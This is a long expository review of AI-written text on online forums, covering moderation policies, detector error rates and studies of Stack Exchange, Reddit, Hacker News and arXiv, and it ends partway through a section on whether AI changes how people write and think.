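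AI text makes up about 5% of Reddit and Wikipedia and as much as 40% of LinkedIn, according to estimates in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026). Gilbert, a researcher who moderates the Reddit community AskHistorians, credits part of the difference to volunteer moderators. The next table applies the formula to several shares of AI text. One column uses a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the other uses the 32% that Stack Exchange measured in 2023. Both assume that the detector catches 90% of AI posts.

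| Share of posts that are AI-written | Wrong flags with 1% false alarms | Wrong flags with 32% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | 95% |
| 5% | 17% | 87% |
| 10% | 9% | 76% |
| 40% | 2% | 35% |

People easily confuse the share of human posts that a detector flags with the share of flagged posts that are human. Stack Exchange found that its "either detector" method wrongly flagged about 50% of human posts, and concluded that half of all flagged posts might be human. But if a tenth of posts were AI-written and the method caught 90% of them, 83% of the flagged posts would be human.

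LessWrong's decision to treat approved members like newcomers is also complicated by the fact that flags are less reliable in a group that posts less AI writing. Suppose 40% of newcomers' posts were AI-written but only 2% of approved members' posts. With a 1% false alarm rate, about 2% of the flags on newcomers would be wrong, compared with 35% of those on members. A human-written post has the same 1% chance of being flagged in either group, but moderators should be much more skeptical of a flag on a member's post. Lowering the threshold makes this worse. If it raised detection to 95% and false alarms to 3%, 61% of the flags on members would be wrong.

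The harm done by wrongly flagging a post as AI-written depends on what follows the flag. A mistaken label may lose the author some readers and can be corrected in a day, but a mistaken suspension stops someone who did nothing wrong from posting. An error rate that is acceptable on the EA Forum could therefore be far too high for the suspensions that Stack Overflow's moderators used to issue.

Enforcement can also depend on one energetic person. DEV, a blogging site for programmers, requires authors to disclose AI assistance. In *Has Sloan Flagged Your Article Lately?*, Nwaneri (2026) describes receiving two notices in one day, for his two DEV essays with the most engagement. A volunteer replied that they were responsible for almost all of these notices. They had decided to search the site for AI-assisted articles because moderation was otherwise fairly inactive. If that volunteer lost interest,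 DEV might keep its rule but stop enforcing it.

### Borrowing and parallel invention

Communities may have similar rules because one copied another, or because each thought of the same solution to the same problem. A link or an acknowledgement is good evidence of copying, but resemblance alone is weak evidence.

By that standard, the EA Forum's policy has a documented connection to LessWrong's. Tremlett and Francis compare the two and call theirs "a chunk less onerous". They revised the comparison after Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong administrator, told them the policies were more similar than they had thought. The EA Forum didn't adopt the labelled blocks, though, and chose a different remedy once its first one failed. LessWrong's policy openly draws on Benson-Tilsen's essay about testimony.

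Stack Overflow's ban also became a model for others. When contributors to Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, found AI answers in their support forum, one linked to the ban as an example to follow. This contributor thought the whole Stack Exchange network had adopted it, though each site could decide for itself. The same contributor also proposed a milder version that would let people use AI to improve the wording of a sentence.

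In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, one participant describes a different approach among Python's developers, a rough consensus that people should disclose the source of any substantial text they didn't write and check it for basic accuracy. This covers plagiarism as well as AI, so moderators would only need to establish that the poster didn't write a passage, not whether a model or another person did.

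The Haskell compiler's developers, whose 2026 draft policy raised the question of second-language writers, had trouble defining their terms. Moritz Angermann proposed calling a text "human-written" only if a person composed every substantive character, and "machine-written" only if no person meaningfully intervened. He put text that people delegate, guide or supervise between the two. Most AI-assisted posts would fall in this middle range. Readers couldn't tell a guided text from a supervised one, so the categories would work only if authors honestly reported which one applied.

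The proposals for an "AI-generated" flag seem more likely to have arisen independently. A member of Lobsters, a smaller site for programmers, suggested one in February 2026, five months before levkk did so on Hacker News. *Proposal* (2026) describes Lobsters members already improvising, either by reporting AI text as spam or by applying the tag for AI-written software to anything a model had helped produce. levkk's post doesn't mention Lobsters, and members of both sites had the same reason to want the flag, though many programmers read both sites and someone may have carried the idea across.

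Communities that use the same software can also end up with more similar rules without copying each other's wording. Oxide and the EA Forum both rely on Pangram, and a commenter on LessWrong's policy named a high Pangram score as one sign that text belongs in a block. If Pangram's developers changed how it scores lightly edited text, they would change what people can publish in several places.

### The norm that AI drafting needs no mention

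Some people favour the opposite norm, that authors can draft a post with a model without disclosing it. On the EA Forum, Vasco Grilo said that he had never used AI-generated text in his posts but didn't think anyone should have to disclose it. He said readers can skim a bad post and downvote it. He cared more about being able to hold whoever published it to account, and wondered about banning anonymous accounts.

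Dawn Drescher saw no reason to treat AI ghostwriting differently from the established practice in which busy senior researchers talk through a subject and junior colleagues write it up. Brad West objected to basing the rule on whether AI drafted the text, because that would label a text whose author had checked every claim and rewritten it with a model many times, but not one that repeated a model's mistaken research in the author's own words.

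Nick Laing answered that readers can use votes to judge an argument, but not to find out whose words they are reading. He wanted to know whether he was talking to a person, and thought undisclosed human ghostwriting was wrong too. He accepted that others didn't share this wish and doubted that the disagreement could be resolved.

Both norms depend on what readers assume when a post carries no label. If most people in a community write their own posts, readers will assume that the author wrote an unlabelled one, and an undisclosed AI draft will mislead them. Readers can infer much less from a missing label when most people use AI. A commenter on *New LessWrong Editor!* expected AI help to become the default and suggested labelling the human-written sections instead, which would feel less like a punishment. But people would then have a reason to use the label falsely, and moderators would still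 need a way to check it.

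## What measurements of technical forums show

Moderators wrote most of these rules from experience with individual posts, without good figures on how much AI text their sites contained. Researchers have since tried to find out. They usually can't see who used a model, so they measure something that AI use ought to change:

| Method | What researchers measure | What else can change the result |
|---|---|---|
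| Marker words | How often texts contain words that models overuse | New topics, or people picking up or avoiding the words |
| AI text detectors | How closely each text resembles known AI writing | New models, or unusual human writing |
| Text similarity | How alike texts by different people are | Length, or everyone discussing the same news |
| Activity counts | How many people ask, answer or submit | Trends that began before ChatGPT |

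### Marker words on Stack Exchange

If people posted AI-written answers despite the rules, words such as "crucial" and "furthermore" should have become more common on Stack Exchange. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, looked for this increase in 3.8 million answers posted on 170 sites between January 2019 and March 2024. Liu left out Stack Overflow because it would have dominated every average and other researchers had already documented its decline.

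Liu took a fixed list of 56 marker words from earlier studies, most of them about scientific writing, before reading any Stack Exchange text. In 2021 and 2022, 5.6% of answers contained at least one of the words. Use of the words stayed close to trend for four years, began to climb in early 2023, and was about 14% above trend from the second quarter of that year.

The frequency of any list of words can change over time, so Liu built 1,000 control lists by replacing each marker word with a random ordinary word that had been about equally common. The control list that rose most ended about 7% above its trend. A general shift toward formal English doesn't explain the difference well either. Other formal words, such as "however" and "significant", fell slightly below trend when every site counted equally, though connectives rose by up to 10% when larger sites counted for more.

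"Ensure" contributed more to the rise than any other word, and without it the rise was 10%. Use of "delve", the most notorious AI word, didn't increase, so a moderator watching only for that word would have missed the change.

A 14% rise in marker words doesn't mean that models wrote 14% of the answers. Suppose models wrote a share $s$ of them, and that those answers contain marker words $k$ times as often as human answers do. Total use of the words then rises by

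$$s(k-1)$$

If model answers use the words five times as often as human answers do, a 14% rise means that models wrote 3.5% of the answers. If they use them only twice as often, models wrote 14%. Nobody knows this ratio, $k$, for Stack Exchange, and it probably differs between sites.

### Where the vocabulary rose

The increase varied widely between sites. Liu ranked the sites by how many of their pre-ChatGPT answers were edited within 30 days. Marker words rose about 29% relative to the control words on the least edited third of sites, about 8% on the middle third and not at all on the most edited third. A graph in the same paper puts the rise on the least edited third at 54%, because it counts small sites as heavily as large ones and compares each group with its own past trend. The biggest increases were on small sites about particular products and technologies, such as Magento and Monero.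 There was no change on Skeptics and Role-playing Games, where people edited more than half of the answers.

Liu tested the pattern with this regression:

$$y_{sm} = \alpha_s + \delta_m + \beta\, r_s\,\mathrm{Post}_m + \lambda_s m + \varepsilon_{sm}$$

Here $y_{sm}$ is the number of different marker words per 100 words of prose on site $s$ in month $m$. The term $\alpha_s$ is the site's usual level, and $\delta_m$ is any change that affected every site that month. The site's rank for editing, $r_s$, runs from about −0.5 for the least edited site to 0.5 for the most edited. $\mathrm{Post}_m$ is 0 before December 2022 and 1 from then on, and $\varepsilon_{sm}$ is whatever remains unexplained. Some versions add $\lambda_s m$, which lets each site follow its own straight-line trend.

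The regression therefore tests whether sites with different editing habits diverged after ChatGPT arrived, and $\beta$ measures by how much. Liu's estimate is −0.0155. The average before ChatGPT was 0.035, so the gap that opened between the least and most edited sites was nearly half that average. When Liu randomly reassigned the editing ranks 2,000 times, no reassignment produced a gap as large. Repeating the analysis with ChatGPT's release date set a year earlier produced almost no gap.

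Liu had expected programming sites to show the largest rise and found the editing pattern only by testing 15 site traits. Testing enough traits will eventually turn up a pattern by chance, but Liu also split the sites randomly into halves 500 times. Editing was the strongest of the 15 traits in the first half 97% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases it also predicted the rise in the other half.

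### Why self-editing predicts the rise

The pattern is even stronger among answers that nobody edited, so it doesn't seem to come from editors deleting the marker words, although the archive keeps only the latest version of each answer and some deletion could have happened. Most edits are by the answer's own author, which doesn't fit well with the explanation that people avoid posting AI text where others will correct it. On the median site, authors edited 27% of answers within 30 days and other people edited 6%. When the regression includes both kinds of edit, self-editing still predicts the rise and other people's edits add little.

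Liu suggests that people who go back to improve their answers may prefer to write them themselves. The kind of site could also explain the difference. Someone who answers a question on a small product-support site may solve one specific problem and never return, and members there may mind AI answers less. Moderators on heavily edited sites may also have deleted more AI answers before anyone archived them. The available deletion records are evidence against this, but they are too incomplete to rule it out.

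The sites where the words didn't rise could also contain plenty of AI text. In the formula above, the rise is zero if models wrote nothing ($s=0$) or if their answers contain no more marker words than human ones ($k=1$). People who revise their answers after posting may also revise a model's draft before posting, and the archive doesn't contain drafts. Liu has no data on who used a model, so Liu can't distinguish less AI use from more careful use.

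Liu's study also can't show whether rules against AI answers worked. Many sites announced such rules within weeks of ChatGPT's release, but the study has no record of which sites did so or when. Without a group of sites known to have had no rule, it can't estimate how far the vocabulary would have risen without the rules. A 29% rise could mean that a rule failed, or that it kept the rise from reaching 60%. The study also leaves out Stack Overflow, which had the best-known ban, and the monthly term $\delta_m$ removes any effect of that ban shared by all the other sites.

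The list may miss words that models overuse when answering technical questions. Liu tried searching instead for the words whose use had grown fastest, but this mostly found subjects that had become popular. One of the resulting lists had "oxygen" and "egypt" among its first 20 words. The method works better on biomedical abstracts, where there is far more text and topics change slowly.

### How much machine text Reddit contains

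Detectors can show more directly where AI text appears, although they make mistakes about individual posts. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined comments from 2022 to 2024 in 51 popular subreddits (Reddit communities). They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector Fast-DetectGPT gave at least a 99% probability that it was. They excluded comments shorter than 250 tokens (about 190 words), which left 9 million of 38 million.

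The table shows the highest monthly share of machine-written comments in each kind of community.

| Kind of community | Highest share | Subreddit and month |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 8.5% | r/teenagers, February 2023 |
| Advice and support | 7.7% | r/malefashionadvice, July 2023 |
| Information | 6.3% | r/askscience, July 2023 |
| Casual conversation | 3.1% | r/funny, May 2023 |
| Debate | 1.3% | r/politics, September 2023 |

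These are peaks, and most months were well below them. About 2% of active users posted all the machine text the study found. Lowering the detector's threshold from 99% to 95% doubles the amount of text classified as machine-written. The detector also flagged some r/teenagers comments written before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues attribute these to earlier text generators, but describe them as repetitive and lacking punctuation, so false alarms seem at least as likely.

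Readers didn't seem to mind the machine-written comments. La Cava and colleagues compared votes on machine-written and human comments from the same subreddit and month. They found no consistent difference in 76 of 102 comparisons, and machine comments tended to get higher scores in 25 of the other 26. The difference was clearest in r/relationship_advice, where a randomly chosen machine comment was more likely to outscore a randomly chosen human comment than the reverse, by about 28 percentage points.

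This could support the quality view, but the comparison is rough. It doesn't account for a comment's subject or its author's popularity, and the machine comments were longer. Some of the favourable months on r/teenagers also came before ChatGPT, so it is doubtful that the detector was finding AI text in them.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, studied whether machine text is building up in the places where people go for answers. They compared subreddits about subjects such as law, personal finance and programming with subreddits about hobbies such as knitting, using a detector to measure how machine-like each group's text became between 2021–22 and 2024–25. The comparison holds even if the detector always scores some communities too high, because the error is the same in both periods.

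To turn a change in score into a share of posts, Ibrahim and Zaki had four models write new versions of 300 real posts and measured how much higher those scored than human ones:

$$\text{extra machine-written share} = \frac{\text{change in average score relative to hobby subreddits}}{\text{gap between machine and human scores}}$$

For posts, the average score rose by 0.053 relative to the hobby subreddits. GPT-4o's versions scored 2.48 higher than human posts, which gives an extra share of $0.053/2.48$, or 2.1%. With GLM-5.2, whose text was hardest to detect, the extra share is 3.4%.

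They found no relative rise in AI text among comments. The more reliable of their two detectors put the change at about −0.5%, with a plausible range from −3.0% to 2.2%. AI comments could still have increased equally in both groups, so this doesn't show that Reddit's answers are free of AI text. Detection was also unreliable for some models. Given a human reply and a machine-written one, the detector La Cava and colleagues used would correctly pick out the machine-written reply 79% of the time for GPT-4o but only 55% to 66% of the time for the other three models, where guessing would give 50%. It should be more accurate on the longer comments in the earlier study, but that study probably missed some machine text too.

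The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports 2026 data from the detector company Pangram, which also suggest that AI text is far more common in standalone posts than in replies. Pangram classified 98% of Reddit replies as human-written. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* explains that the data came from people who had installed Pangram's browser extension and agreed to share their results. These people may not read the same things as other Reddit users.

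For comparison, Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) tracks AI writing on English-language web pages. In July 2026, it found significant signs of AI writing on 10% of a random sample of 10,000 pages. A second detector agreed with the first on 96% of pages, but two detectors that label most pages human will often agree by chance. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is good enough to follow a trend but not to judge a single page.

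### When longer answers look like convergence

Even if every post had a human author, people might be starting to write alike. Researchers often test this by turning texts into embeddings and averaging the *cosine similarity* of every pair, a score that is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For $n$ texts, the average is

$$H = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j} x_i\cdot x_j$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, scaled to length 1. If $H$ rises after ChatGPT's release, it is tempting to conclude that AI is making the community more uniform.

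*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. Liu and Shu measured $H$ on eight Stack Exchange sites using DeBERTa, a language model not trained to judge similarity. On two of the technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, $H$ jumped after November 2022 by about 1.6 times its usual month-to-month variation. A supporter of the aggregate claim would expect such a jump.

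But answers on both sites had also grown longer, from an average of 103 words to 109 on one and from 95 to 110 on the other. DeBERTa produces more similar embeddings for longer texts, regardless of topic. When Liu and Shu cut 5,000 long answers to their first ten words, $H$ was 0.902, compared with 0.955 for the same answers at full length.

They then replaced each answer with a random one of almost the same length, which removed any real change in what people were writing. $H$ still jumped by slightly more than in the real data. Once they accounted for length, none of the three embedding models they tried showed the technical sites converging.

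Liu had made the same mistake a few months earlier, in an August 2026 paper claiming that conservative Reddit users began writing more alike after ChatGPT, while progressive users didn't. Liu withdraws the claim in the paper's November version, *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026). The conservative users' comments had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. The similarity measure had fallen as the comments got shorter, and when it levelled off, the change looked like an effect of ChatGPT. With a better measure, the effect fell from 0.96 to 0.13 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

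Another problem, besides length, is that similarity rises when people discuss the same news, even if they disagree about it. One of the largest jumps in Liu and Shu's Reddit data came in the week of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel.

None of this overturns the experiments in which people write with or without AI. When Liu and Shu reanalysed a well-known one on short stories, the AI-assisted stories were still more alike than the unassisted ones with all three embedding programs. Because people are randomly assigned to use AI or not, the results are less exposed to much of what changes on a forum over several years. The evidence that AI can make writing more uniform is therefore much better than the evidence that it has already done so on technical forums.

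### People leaving and AI text arriving

The share of AI text on a forum can rise without anyone posting more of it. Suppose people write 90 posts a month and models write 10. If half of the human posts disappear because people ask a chatbot instead, the AI share rises from 10% to 18%, or 10 of 55 posts. A ban on AI text would not bring those people back.

Both changes may have happened on Stack Exchange. Among the third of sites with the least editing, where marker words rose most, monthly answers at the median site roughly halved. Liu found the same pattern among newcomers and established authors, so a change in the proportion of newcomers doesn't explain it.

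Early research concentrated on people leaving the forums. Ibrahim and Zaki list estimates that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by 25% (del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 2024) or by an average of 14% (Xue and colleagues, 2026). On Reddit, Gao and Hahn (2025) found an 8.3% fall in posts to advice communities, while Burtch and colleagues (2024) found no such fall in developer communities.

Ibrahim and Zaki think that some of the disagreement comes from trends that were already under way. In the year around ChatGPT's release, six subreddits for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, lost 18% of their posts relative to hobby subreddits. When the researchers repeated the comparison at 66 earlier dates, the average drop was almost the same. These communities had been shrinking at about that rate for years, so the 18% drop doesn't show that people had started asking ChatGPT instead.

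In the 26 subreddits that give practical information, posts rose by an estimated 5.1%, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts could have hidden a fall in human-written ones. To hide a fall as large as Gao and Hahn's, AI would have had to write about 5.1% more of the posts, relative to hobby subreddits. Estimates of this difference are lower, at 2.1% to 3.4%, but for three of the four models the margin of error extends past 5.1%. The main comparison also ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots. The results don't necessarily conflict with those from Stack Overflow, whose stricter rules may have given people more reason to ask a chatbot.

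### Who answers on Stack Overflow

In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT changed the roles people play on Stack Overflow, using data from the year before its release and the year after. They classified users with at least ten posts in the first year as consumers if at least 80% of those posts were questions, and as producers if at least 80% were answers. The 95% of users with fewer posts formed a separate group.

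After ChatGPT's release, consumers asked fewer questions and posted more answers on average, while producers posted fewer answers. Consumers' answers also became slightly more similar to GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions. The share of consumers' answers that askers accepted fell by about 2 percentage points, while the share for producers rose by about 2.3.

Kim and colleagues' own breakdown casts doubt on their suggestion that AI helped consumers to start answering questions. The number of consumers who posted any answers fell from 7,308 to 3,413, and only 611 of those 3,413 hadn't answered before. The average number of answers per answering consumer rose largely because people who answered only once or twice had stopped. Those who kept answering posted about as many answers as before. Multiplying the number of people who answered by their average number of answers suggests that consumers'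 total answers fell by about 43%.

The way Kim and colleagues assigned the roles may also have produced part of the shift. Someone who happened to ask unusually many questions in the first year counts as a consumer, and will probably post a more ordinary mix in the second year even without ChatGPT. For the same reason, producers will tend to answer less. The researchers tried other cut-offs, but this doesn't remove the problem. They could test for it by assigning roles in an earlier year and checking whether the same shift appears before ChatGPT.

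The fall in accepted answers is harder to explain this way, and it fits the worry that AI helps people post answers they can't check. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions contained errors. But only the person asking decides which answer to accept, and they may trust an established user more. The data also end in November 2023, so they can't show how often answers written with current models are wrong.

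### Hacker News, LessWrong and arXiv

Most of the figures for Hacker News come from its members' own counts. In February 2026, Marginalia's *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* compared about 700 recent comments from new accounts with about 700 recent comments overall. Em dashes, arrows and similar symbols appeared in 17.5% of the new accounts' comments and 1.8% of the overall sample, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by chance. This suggests that many new accounts use models, but some people type em dashes and AI-written comments can easily omit them, so the figures don't measure the share of comments written by AI.

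A forum can also feel full of AI because so much of the discussion is about it. In *How much of HN is AI?*, lcamtuf checked the top five Hacker News stories for each day of February 2026 and found only three days without news about language models. lcamtuf separately used Pangram to check which stories AI had probably written, then read the flagged ones and thought the results made sense.

LessWrong and the EA Forum both scan posts with a detector, so their moderators could publish much better figures. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* says that moderators spent months looking at what the detector caught, but doesn't say how much it caught. Outsiders can't recover the figure by scanning the site, because LessWrong automatically rejects the posts that score highest. The EA Forum's July announcement gives no rate either, though the forum's labels would let someone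 count AI-written posts from then on.

Submissions to arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, have recently risen sharply. Contaldi (2026) measured the rise from submission records alone and did not try to detect AI text. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8% a year from 2022 until late 2025, much as they had before. From December 2025 to September 2026, they were 17% above that trend. Mathematics papers not also listed under computer science more than doubled, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026, and the number with a single author rose by 70%. In October, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month.

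The surge began just after companies released models that could work on long tasks by themselves, and Contaldi suspects a connection. It was also larger in theoretical fields than in experimental ones, as one would expect if AI is better at writing and formal reasoning than at running a laboratory. On the other hand, mathematicians had the lowest use of a popular coding agent in the one survey Contaldi cites. Submission counts also treat a valuable proof and a padded paper alike. (An AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft of Contaldi's paper, under his direction.)

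Estimates of AI writing in papers depend heavily on what researchers count. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) found that by the end of 2025, 89% of a large collection of biomedical papers contained more AI-associated vocabulary than expected. That figure includes papers whose authors used a model only to polish their English. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) examined 430 computer science papers that the detector Pangram had flagged from their titles and abstracts, and found that Pangram flagged the full text of only 57.9% of them. Some authors evidently use a model to write the abstract and write more of the paper themselves.

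### Outcomes that nobody has measured well

Critics of AI writing worry more about whether a forum still corrects its mistakes than about vocabulary. Researchers could study this using the revision history that Stack Exchange keeps for each answer. Liu suggests having experts rate the accuracy of 2023 answers from the least and most edited sites, then recording how often someone corrected the wrong ones. Researchers would also need ratings of answers from before ChatGPT to tell whether AI had changed anything. Without those ratings, a fall in corrections could mean either that members had stopped checking or that there were fewer mistakes.

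Trust is harder to study because votes measure it poorly. A reader can upvote a helpful comment about their relationship and still feel less sure that anyone on the site is a real person. Researchers would have to ask the same members repeatedly whether they believe what they read and whether they would rely on a stranger's answer. They would also need to find people who have left, since the members who lost the most trust may be the hardest to reach.

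There is even less evidence on whether new ideas last. Kim and colleagues found that 3.3% of producers' questions after ChatGPT's release had a tag that hadn't existed before, compared with 1.9% of consumers' questions. A new tag may only mean that a company has released a new version of its software. It doesn't show whether people read an unfamiliar argument, raised useful objections to it or approached a problem differently a year later because of it. Researchers would need to follow individual ideas from the first post through later discussions, and compare them with ideas from before 2022, because most new ideas had no lasting effect then either.

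## Whether AI writing changes how people write, speak and think

AI writing could change a forum's members in ways that deleting every AI-written post would not undo. After years of reading such posts and, for many members, writing with models, they might have picked up words common in AI writing, drifted towards the opinions found in it, or lost the habit of working out a sentence for themselves.

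To show that AI has changed how people use language, researchers have to rule out *direct use*, where people paste in text a model wrote. If pasting alone makes "crucial" more common, the rise will end when people stop pasting. Their own language has changed only if they choose the word more often when no model is helping them. This is *imitation*, whether or not they notice it.

### Words in speech and in the news

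Speech is a good place to look for imitation of chatbots, since few people read a chatbot's words aloud during a conversation. Anderson and colleagues compared unscripted science and technology podcasts from before and after ChatGPT's release. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) looked for a similar change in written news. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California, measured how much the complexity of writing varies between texts.

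| Texts | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts | Mostly 2019–21 with 2023–25 | 20 AI-associated words rose by about 23% on a weighted average. Their synonyms rose by about 3%, which could be chance |
| 298 million news sentences in 34 languages | 2020–21 with 2023–24 | Each language's top 20 AI-associated words rose by 15.1% on average. Comparison words fell by 4.5% |
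| 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts | Monthly trends before and after November 2022 | Variation in complexity fell after ChatGPT's release in all three |

The rise in the podcasts was uneven. "Boast" and "surpass" more than doubled, though both started below two uses per million words. "Delve" went from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million, which could be chance, while "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. "Align" rose by 37%, perhaps because more guests were talking about aligning AI.

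Anderson and colleagues took equal numbers of early and late episodes from each podcast, but the episodes weren't equally long. By their word counts, Lex Fridman's podcast, which often features AI researchers, supplied about 21% of the words in the early period and 31% in the late one. Some of the change could therefore come from one show and its guests. The comparison also can't show whether use of the words would have risen anyway, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge.

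*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) accounts for existing trends better, by estimating how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. The estimate comes from a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other words whose past frequency tracked that of "delve". In 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, "delve" rose above the estimate by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.010). Academics may read from a script that a model helped to write, but the same pattern appeared in podcasts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts the podcast data at about 740,000 hours.

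*When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which people used a word more often after an AI partner had used it, even once the conversation ended. People copy each other's words too, but *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites evidence that they copy more when they believe their partner is a computer.

Models have therefore probably changed how some people speak, though so far not by much. If the rise in "delve" on podcasts was real, someone who speaks 15,000 words a day would say it about one extra time every seven weeks. Podcast guests who discuss science and technology probably resemble members of LessWrong or Hacker News more than most people do, so the finding may well apply to those members too. But it doesn't show how much of the rise in marker words on Stack Exchange came from people imitating models, because people there could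 also paste in a model's answer.

Juzek's news study has the same difficulty, since journalists can use models directly. To find the words associated with AI in each language, Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences and compared its endings with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 16 of the journalists' endings and 5,180 of the model's. Verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the words the model overused most in 24 of the 34 languages.

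The later rise in these words varied widely, from 88.9% in Romanian to 25.5% in English, and in eight languages they became less common, including Persian (−33.2%) and Japanese (−29.9%). The archive doesn't record which outlet each sentence came from, so a change in the mix of outlets could have caused some of these shifts. In the ten languages with records going back to 2012, Juzek found that words for care, emphasis and importance rose much faster after 2022 than before. The study is good evidence that the change isn't confined to English, but it can't distinguish journalists who have absorbed a model's vocabulary from those who pasted in text a model wrote.

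### Whether human writing is becoming less varied

A few fashionable words could spread without making people's writing more alike overall. To test for a broader change, Sourati and colleagues scored the complexity of each text and calculated the variance of the scores for each month. Among computer science abstracts, the variance was already falling before ChatGPT, and afterwards it fell nearly three times as fast. Among Reddit stories, the variance showed little trend before ChatGPT and a clear decline afterwards.

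They then used a *Granger test*, which checks whether adding one series' past values improves predictions of another series made from its own past. The share of AI-written text helped predict later variance for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for local news. The test can't establish a cause, because something else may drive both series. The Reddit result is also fragile, because the test used 20 months of past values for each series with only 83 months of data available.

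Local news had the only significant sudden drop when ChatGPT was released. For ChatGPT to have caused it, contributors would have had to start using it almost immediately, so a change in who wrote for the site or how the site edited their work could explain the drop at least as well.

The best-known figure from this research, a 21–50% fall in variance, comes from a separate experiment. Sourati and colleagues had three older models, including GPT-3.5, rewrite stories and abstracts that predated ChatGPT. Most combinations of model and prompt reduced the variance, but it rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. This is evidence about what happens when a model rewrites a text, but it doesn't show that the original writers would write more alike if they later worked alone.

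In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak*, Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the research, makes the stronger claim that even people who don't use LLMs start to write more like them, because they get used to an idealized and predictable form of language. The podcast evidence makes this kind of imitation plausible. But his team had no record of who used a model, and their detector is best at finding text that is largely machine-written, so a text it classified as human could still have been heavily edited by a model.

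Other measures of variety in scientific writing don't show a general decline. Kosch and colleagues found that vocabulary in papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction became more varied. From 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, papers shared more phrases, but by 2026 the overlap had returned to its historical level. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers. Variety barely changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it declined at an almost constant rate, which doesn't look like a sudden effect of ChatGPT. In health and life sciences the decline steepened after 2022, but much of the similarity came from standard passages that many journals require.

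*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) compared papers from outside the United States that showed signs of AI assistance with similar papers that didn't. The assisted papers moved closer to American scientific English, by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024. Because the unassisted papers are the baseline, the comparison measures only the effect of using AI directly and would miss any change in people who imitate AI prose without using it.

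Models can also influence people who are trying not to sound like them. A journalism trainer told Axios that he now avoids em dashes and worries that readers will take his writing for AI. "Delve" fell from about 22 uses per million words in biomedical abstracts in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025, according to Anderson and colleagues, who suggest that the word may have acquired a stigma. Forum members have an unusually strong reason to avoid such words because other members may accuse them of using AI. Use of words associated with AI could therefore fall even if AI has a lasting influence on how people write.

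### Ideas, values and opinions

Variety in ideas matters more to a technical forum than variety in wording. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) gave people five minutes to write a short argument and five to write a short creative piece. One group had no AI, another had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and a third had both, each with its own role. For the argument, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other looked at logic and evidence. The assistants commented as people wrote, in at most 50 words at a time. Of the 419 people recruited, 247 produced two usable pieces.

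Another model then reduced each piece to three to five key points, and the researchers measured how similar different writers' points were. Average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. One assistant reduced the average distance between points by about 5%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.033). The difference between one assistant and two is more likely to be chance (p = 0.065), so the experiment is only weak evidence that a second assistant restores variety. The two assistants also had different roles, and giving one model both roles might have worked just as well.

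Writers who used AI scored higher on their essays than those who didn't, by 0.33 points on a 5-point scale with one assistant and 0.23 with two. However, GPT-5.2 graded the essays, and it had also advised many of the writers. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human raters on a sample of 83 essays.

Like most experiments on homogenization, this one measured people's ideas while the assistant was still available. It supports the worry that helping each writer can reduce variety across the group, as in the toy model of falling variety. It can't show whether the same people would have had less varied ideas the next day without the assistant. A forum member who thinks about a subject for weeks before opening a chatbot may also be harder to influence than someone who has five minutes to respond to an unfamiliar prompt.

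In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) examined whether chatting with an AI had effects that remained after the chat ended. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, including whether to take a better job in another city when a partner likes the current one. For each dilemma, people wrote advice and then answered questions about their own values on a scale from 1 to 6. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending anything.

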